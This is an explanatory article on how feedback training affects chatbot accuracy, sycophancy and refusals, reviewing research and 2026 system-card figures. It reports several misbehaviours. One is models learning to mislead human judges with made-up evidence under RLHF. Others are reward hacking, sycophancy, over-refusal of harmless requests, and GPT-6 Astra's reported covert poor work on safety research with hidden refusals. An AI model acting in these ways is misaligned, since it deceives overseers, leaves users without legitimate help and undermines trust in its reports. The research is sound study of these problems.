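They also devised Source-Aware Cleaning, a method for repairing existing data. It reverses the label when all eight reward models disagree with the rater, since most of those labels are mistakes. It removes harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agree with the rater, since these often contain two bad answers. It keeps everything else, including disagreements over taste.

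The researchers used DPO to train one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 prompts and judged the copy trained on cleaned data to be as good or better 77 percent of the time, though this measures general quality, not truth. The method is good at finding accidental rating mistakes, but it would not find a false belief that the rater shares with the reward models, because their judgments would agree. When both answers in a pair are false, discarding the pair also leaves the chatbot without an example of the right answer.

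### Can feedback training make errors harder to spot?

If raters approve of convincing mistakes, training on their ratings could make a chatbot's mistakes more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect, which they call "U-Sophistry" (U for unintended). They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could tell when a human judge was wrong.

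The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then trained them further with PPO. They ran the reading experiment twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument and once with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the second task. Judges in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers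 imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had dismissed careless applicants after a practice round, and they paid more for correct judgments. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

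Judges had three minutes per reading question to look at the passage and the model's argument. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

The main measure was the false positive rate, or how often judges accepted a wrong answer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

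| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After RLHF, judges' overall approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the later model, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Depending on the experiment, 71 to 90 percent of judges made more errors when judging the later model's answers.

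Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. In one case, it produced statistics that a judge cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 27 percent of the full set.

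In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that bugs in the training setup may explain much of this. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The models therefore couldn't reward accuracy, only arguments that sounded good.

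The chatbot saw only the beginning of each passage during training, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A model without that information can still learn to sound as if it knows the answer, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

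They first reran the version with general ratings roughly as it was, and again the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the chatbot reason before choosing. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 percent, about what guessing would produce, to 72 percent. They found no sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

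Chandna and colleagues re-examined only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They attribute the reward hacking to the missing text. But in one run they kept the new model and prompts and removed the text again, and the reward hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. Something else they changed must therefore also have mattered.

They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

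Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with hired raters.

The original authors reply that they limited the information on purpose. They say that real raters also have little time and can't check a long article for every answer, and that judges in some earlier research had not seen the whole text. They still describe the effect as unintended, but acknowledge that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues respond that the earlier judges had other aids, and that the published paper never mentions these limits.

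The reply is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since hurried raters do judge partly by how plausible an argument sounds. It's less convincing for the chatbot, because a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

The figures from before RLHF are useful whichever side is right. The judges accepted more than 40 percent of wrong reading answers and about 30 percent of wrong programs, even though they had the passage in front of them, had done a practice round and earned more for being correct.

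### What helps raters

More time should help raters notice false statements, but Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their experiment can't show by how much. Money alone may not be enough to ensure that raters read carefully. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to judge summaries. The researchers screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy to see, but only 24 percent passed. They concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective judgments about long texts. Workers in the Hosking study almost always noticed when an answer was to the wrong question, but they mostly had less to read.

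Giving raters a checklist of errors is a simple way to improve their scores. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when they looked for those errors first.

A developer can't simply rely on people who describe themselves as experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for those who didn't and 80.8 percent for local students with a background in the subject. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers misunderstood what kind of expertise the question meant.

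Training may also make raters less generous. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 measures of empathy. Neither study involved fact-checking, where subject knowledge would presumably matter more.

**Several raters and an AI fact-checker.** The most direct measurements come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers used online research to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. These figures include true sentences that raters correctly accepted, so they don't show what share of the false sentences raters caught.

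The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than the human majority. It repeated each check 50 times and used the share of runs that reached the same verdict as a measure of its confidence.

The AI fact-checker was right on only 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, while people were right on 71.3 percent of them. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent, which is about 38 more sentences judged correctly.

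This approach depends on knowing which answers need a person's attention. *ACT as Human* (2025) gives another example, using questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered about 70 percent of them correctly, and the researchers limited human correction to 30 percent of its answers. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when they chose those answers at random, and to 86 to 88 percent when AI models picked the answers that looked wrong.

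AI models can sometimes replace crowdworkers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models' labels for texts matched those of human coders more often than crowdworkers' labels did, although matching labels can still be inaccurate.

An AI model can also point out possible errors for a person to confirm or reject. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues did this with summaries that people had already checked against their source articles. They told a model to list anything that might be wrong, even at the risk of false alarms, and then reviewed its suggestions themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31 percent, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier raters had judged consistent with the article, 128 contained errors.

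Researchers, not crowdworkers, reviewed these suggestions, and they could check them against the source text. Their review was needed because the best of the four models they tested could not find errors reliably on its own. Models tended to overlook statements that were true but did not appear in the article, and they also wrongly reported missing details as errors.

Raters may stop checking for themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance and found that people relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing only the search results and quotations avoided this, though raters then depend on what the search finds.

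In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data that an AI model had extracted from tables of emissions figures. They had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. People who viewed AI less favorably were more accurate, because they let fewer of its mistakes stand.

Jain and colleagues found that search results and quotations no longer made raters more accurate once the raters had improved with practice. Help that pushed raters toward a verdict made them less accurate than no help.

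## Does feedback training make a chatbot more accurate?

Feedback training can make a chatbot more accurate if the model has already learned the right answer, or if it learns to say that it doesn't know. Feedback training is a poor way to teach facts that pretraining left out. It can also make a chatbot less accurate if raters favor agreement or confidence over truth.

### Bringing out what a model already knows

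If a model has learned both the vinegar claim and its correction, feedback from raters who know the right answer can make the model give the correction more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including the InstructGPT study, in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Feedback training can make a chatbot slightly more accurate even when it doesn't directly target facts. In *Empathy by Design* (2025), a study of healthcare conversations, DPO raised factual consistency scores by about 7 to 10 percent. The scores came from automated measures, one of which relies on a language model's judgment.

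Feedback works much less well for correcting unrelated facts one at a time. Ratings of answers about a thousand people's birthdays would not help a model with anyone else's. The model can still apply the style of the preferred answers to other questions, such as by giving an exact date, but if it never learned the date, it has to make one up.

*FLAME* (2024) reports that a model wrote more accurate biographies with retrieved documents than without them. But a model fine-tuned on these more accurate biographies was less accurate than one fine-tuned on biographies written without documents. DPO had the same problem when the preferred answers came from the model with documents. It worked when the model wrote all the answers without documents and the researchers used a fact-checking score to choose the preferred ones.

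### Why true text can still lead to false answers

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Some hallucinations repeat false statements in the training data, as the vinegar claim does. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce others even if all of that data were true.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

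Their proof compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without any extra training: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The two error rates are then related as follows:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

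A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. The last term, δ (delta), measures how much the model's probabilities deviate from the training text at the cutoff, and standard pretraining keeps it small. If the model misjudges 10 percent of the statements about birthdays, the share of birthdays it gets wrong when writing them will be at least 19 percent minus δ.

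Models make few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from how many appear only once in the training data, which indicates how many similar facts are missing from it entirely. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears on thousands of pages, so a model is unlikely to get it wrong, whereas a stranger's may appear in a single obituary or nowhere.

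A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. But pretraining teaches a model to imitate its documents, and documents about people mostly give dates instead of admitting ignorance. Removing false pages can't solve this problem, because the model is guessing a date it doesn't know rather than repeating an error. Later training could solve it by teaching the model when to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable, though they accept it for base models.

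### How scoring can reward guessing

Chatbots still guess after feedback training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 70 correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses, with a 20 percent chance of being right each time, so on average it gets six more right and 24 wrong. The second model scores higher, 76 to 70, even though it gave 24 false answers and the first gave none. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second would score 52 and the first would still score 70.

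The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If p is the chance that the answer is right and each wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know," only when p is greater than t. A developer who wants answers only when the model is at least 75 percent sure should therefore deduct three points for each error. (The paper prints two points for this case, but its own formula gives three.)

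| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a passable answer with made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question. They think adding a few more hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

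The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores. A test affects a model only if developers train on similar scoring or use the test results to choose between versions. Ratings can create the same incentive without any test, since crowdworkers in the Hosking study marked answers down more for refusing than for any other fault.

Training can also make a model's confidence less informative. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives an answer a 70 percent probability. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Worse calibration makes these probabilities less useful to a developer deciding when the chatbot should decline to answer.

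### When raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

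The researchers then looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features correctly 71.3 percent of the time.

Raters tended to favor answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, and this agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose. They also tended to favor truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percent. The preferences for agreement and truth conflict when the user is wrong.

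To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies to users who believed them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the truthful reply less often as the misconceptions got harder.

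For each misconception in this experiment, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. A typical sycophantic reply would be less persuasive, so the 95 and 45 percent figures are close to the worst case.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this behavior more common. They sort a model's possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct. In the notation of the RLHF formulas, where a small β means strong training (their own β is the inverse), agreement increases when:

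average of exp(r / β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r / β) over correcting answers

The averages use the model's probabilities from before preference training. When training is weak, the condition holds if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When training is strong, a few exceptionally well-written agreeing answers with very high rewards can satisfy the condition even if most agreeing answers score poorly.

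A slight bias among raters does the most damage on questions where the model already gives mixed answers. Suppose a user insists that vinegar works as well as bleach, and the chatbot agrees in 40 percent of its replies. If replies that agree score 0.2 points higher than replies that correct the user, about 55 percent of raters would prefer agreement. Training would then raise the rate of agreement from 40 to 50 percent with β at 0.5, or to 83 percent with β at 0.1. If the chatbot had initially agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same bias with β at 0.5 would raise the rate to about 1.5 percent.

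Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a bias. They wrote prompts in which users suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing with the user scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Ratings can thus favor replies that correct a user's mistake on most questions but favor replies that reinforce it on a large minority.

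Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the vinegar example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep agreement at 40 percent. The penalty would prevent training from making the chatbot more sycophantic but would not correct the replies that were already wrong. The developer would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs during training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that would work, but they do not test it on a chatbot.

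They also suspect that bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception, while a hired rater might know better. They haven't tested this idea either, but it would apply to every thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

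OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, is more specific. It says a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably amplified the shift toward agreeable answers, and that changes to memory and newer training data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change mattered, so the case doesn't prove that the clicks alone were responsible.

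The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. Automated tests of the update's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a release.

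The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. In the trial, OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot. A model that has learned to please people who click will look better in a trial that counts their clicks.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call." It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

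### How much of the problem comes from ratings?

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used one test of whether a model abandons a right answer when a user objects, another of whether it echoes a user's opinions, and a third of whether it spares a user's feelings when giving advice. Averaging their figures over the three models gives these rates:

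| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Spares the user's feelings | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The largest increases in sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in the example answers they choose as well as in people's ratings.

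These results don't contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The three models are small, and their preference training used DPO or a similar method on fixed sets of comparisons, not a continuing reward based on users' clicks. But sycophancy in a finished chatbot doesn't necessarily come from raters. In these models, ratings also did little to filter out sycophancy that was already there.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. In some prompts, a sentence before the question claimed that a wrong option was correct. Every base model gave these claims some weight, and more when they came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Models apparently learn this deference in pretraining,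 from text in which experts are usually more reliable.

In other prompts, the researchers waited for an answer and then objected, without giving a reason or suggesting an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally sure. This result conflicts with the first row of the table, where base models gave in more. Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and increasingly forceful arguments, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

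Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim influences it enough to outweigh its initial preference for its own answer. Later training tends to strengthen that preference, so a finished chatbot may change its answer less often than its base model even though the user's mistaken claim influences it just as much.

### Rewarding checked facts instead of approval

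A developer can avoid some of these problems by using fact-checking to decide which answers to reward. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), researchers compared pairs of answers by how well reference texts supported them, then trained models to prefer the better-supported answer. These models were more accurate than RLHF models by at least 23 percent on biographies and 12 percent on medical questions. The training method was standard, so the improvement came from changing how the preferred answer was chosen.

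Later researchers, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), used fact-checking as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their AI fact-checker works claim by claim, much like Google DeepMind's. When they rewarded the model only for the share of its claims that were correct, it learned to write much shorter answers, because stating one safe fact is easier than getting 50 right.

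Rewarding detail as well led to a different trick. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and followed this with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore settled on a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ (lambda) and μ (mu) are the weights given to detail and overall quality.

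Suppose one answer has nine correct claims out of ten and another has 45 out of 60. If λ were 0.1 and W were the same for both, the other two terms would add up to 1.05 for the first answer and 1.12 for the second. The longer answer would score higher despite having 15 errors instead of one. Fact-checking can't determine how many errors extra detail is worth, so the developer has to decide.

On six tests that require long answers, this reward lowered the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points. Answers also contained 23 percent more correct facts, and a language model rated them at least as helpful as before. Checking an answer used to take about two minutes, too slow for training on many thousands of answers, but the team reduced it to less than five seconds.

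*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. An answer scores one point if nothing in it contradicts the web pages the system retrieved, and zero otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores the same as a correct answer.

In the three-answer example, with β at 0.5, this rule would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.68 and of "I don't know" from 0.20 to 0.27, while the confident, wrong answer would fall from 0.30 to 0.05. The simple pass-or-fail reward made the wrong answer almost as rare, but it also made "I don't know" rarer. The new rule doesn't push the model to abstain on everything, because the penalty for drifting preserves the original ratio of correct answers to "I don't know".

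The researchers tested the rule on Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already completed its normal training. On short factual questions, its share of wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent, mostly because it abstained more. When told to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before. The training made the model much better at abstaining when it would otherwise have been wrong, but taught it few new facts.

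In longer answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3 percent. The paper gives the starting share as 61.9 percent in one place and 76.2 percent in another, but the reduction is close to 40 percent either way. The model still made nearly as many correct claims as before.

Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell by only 1.4 percent. In the same experiments, a reward based on the share of correct claims lowered that score by 22.8 percent, although the Meta team saw no loss of helpfulness with its three-part version. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10 percent, which limited the side effects. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both teams' rewards as representative baselines for its own approach.

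A fact-checking reward is only as reliable as its sources, so if the retrieved pages all repeat the vinegar claim, the false answer earns the point. The rule penalizes only contradictions, so it also misses made-up details that none of the pages mention. The researchers tried to limit this by dropping any training question for which they found fewer than three usable pages, but that leaves out the obscure subjects on which models' answers are most often guesses.

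### What a hallucination rate counts

The published error rates depend heavily on how each test counts errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. It was wrong on 20 percent of all the questions but 25 percent of those it tried to answer. If a long answer makes 20 claims and one is false, its error rate is 5 percent when the test counts false claims and 100 percent when it counts answers with any error.

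The 60.6 percent for Qwen3-8B is a share of questions, averaged over a set of short factual questions and a multiple-choice science test. Both sets are difficult, and an abstention does not count as an error. The 61.9 percent for its longer answers is a share of claims. The test counts a claim as false if the retrieved text does not support it, so some claims counted as false may be true. This is stricter than the training rule, which passes a claim unless a page contradicts it.

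The researchers chose questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, so neither figure is the chance that an everyday answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B is also a small model from 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about the larger chatbots that companies released in 2026.

Newer training methods don't automatically lower hallucination rates. On the six tests of long answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning stage. QwQ-32B's rate was 13 points higher than that of the comparable Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that the reinforcement learning behind these reasoning models rewarded correct math and code but put little emphasis on factual accuracy.

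## Does feedback training remove dangerous knowledge or teach refusal?

Feedback training mainly teaches refusal. It can make a chatbot decline almost every openly dangerous request, but researchers who look inside trained models usually find that the old abilities remain.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Refusal training starts from written rules about what a chatbot should decline. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the current version rests on five values, including "Minimize harm." Raters and AI judges apply rules like these when they compare answers.

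Bai and colleagues described Anthropic's influential early work on this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Lambert explains that a worker talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation.

Raters should mostly agree when they compare a refusal with directions for making a poisonous gas. Suppose a chatbot gives the directions in 70 percent of its replies and refuses in 30 percent. If 88 percent of raters prefer the refusal, it earns a reward two points higher than the directions, and training with β at 0.5 raises refusals to 96 percent of replies. If 98 percent of raters prefer it, the difference is four points, and after the same training the directions appear in fewer than one reply in a thousand.

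Many comparisons are harder than this one. In the harmlessness data that Yeh and colleagues studied, for example, both answers were often bad.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless questions, which researchers call over-refusal. Someone who asks which cleaning products they should never mix wants to avoid making toxic gas, but the question shares many words with a dangerous one. If the reward model has learned mostly from dangerous requests, it may score a refusal highly for the harmless question too. To prevent this, developers also need comparisons in which raters prefer the helpful answer to a refusal.

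### Refusal rates in 2026

A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment.

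Anthropic also measures both kinds of error. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives these results for single requests on three sensitive subjects:

| Subject | Safe replies to risky requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Safe replies on Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 0.15% | 100% | 0.19% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 0.09% | 100% | 0.45% |
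| Disordered eating | 96.89% | 0.01% | 99.67% | 0.07% |

A safe reply can be a refusal or a supportive answer that points someone toward help. On Claude.ai, the company's own chat service, the model also receives standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which made its replies safer on the last two subjects. The instructions may also have made the model refuse more harmless questions about self-harm, though the margins of error overlap.

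Long conversations are harder. Anthropic found that Opus 5 without the instructions behaved appropriately throughout 86 percent of test conversations about child safety and 69 percent of those about suicide and self-harm. With the instructions, the figures were 99 and 90 percent. A single bad reply fails the whole conversation, so these scores should be lower than those for single requests. A model that replied well 97 percent of the time would complete only about 74 percent of ten-reply conversations without a mistake.

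Two other Claude models show how the two kinds of error can trade off. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview replied safely 97.84 percent of the time overall, compared with 99.27 percent for the older Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview refused only 0.06 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6. At these rates, Mythos Preview would give 143 more unsafe replies per 10,000 harmful requests and 65 fewer unnecessary refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. In a simple weighted average of the two scores, Opus 4.6 comes out ahead if safety gets more than about 31 percent of the weight.

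Nearly all of the difference in safety came from one subject, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent. A model with an overall rate of 98 percent can therefore still have a serious weakness. The overall rate also depends on the test. Anthropic reported 98.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 in its 2025 system card, but it has since changed its tests, and it added the subject of illegal substances for Mythos Preview.

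Results are also less consistent when models act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often. On coding tests related to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones.

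Refusal rates are lowest in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can also fail to help without openly refusing, which a test that counts refusals would miss. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, researchers began complaining in late August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on AI safety research. OpenAI then tested the model against hidden checklists. The model completed 10 percent of the items on tasks involving safety research and 16 percent on tasks involving ordinary capability tests. In some cases it had quietly stopped working on material it classed as unsafe, when it should have said it would not help.

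OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. It suspects safety training accidentally rewarded hidden refusals, and it found one automated grader that rated them above open ones.

### Harm that raters can't recognize

Raters easily recognize a slur or a threat, but they can miss harm in technical details. If two answers to a chemistry question both look like textbook material, a rater untrained in chemistry may not notice that one includes the step that makes it dangerous.

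Specialists who reviewed Claude Opus 5 found problems of this kind. In conversations about disordered eating, the model often calculated calorie totals to convince people they were eating dangerously little, although specialists in eating disorders advise against drawing attention to numbers. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes recommended strategies that clinicians dispute. An ordinary rater might have preferred these answers because they were thorough and meant to help.

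A refusal can also reveal too much. Opus 5 tended to explain its refusals at length, which Anthropic mostly considers an improvement. But when it refused to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, it gave enough detail to help someone anticipate how platforms detect such posts.

A rater can run a program, see that it does what the user asked, and miss that it isn't secure. For example, a login page may accept the right password and reject the wrong one while storing every password where an intruder could read it. Ordinary tests won't reveal this because they check only what the program is meant to do. Judges in the Wen study often accepted programs that failed at the task itself, and security flaws should be harder to notice.

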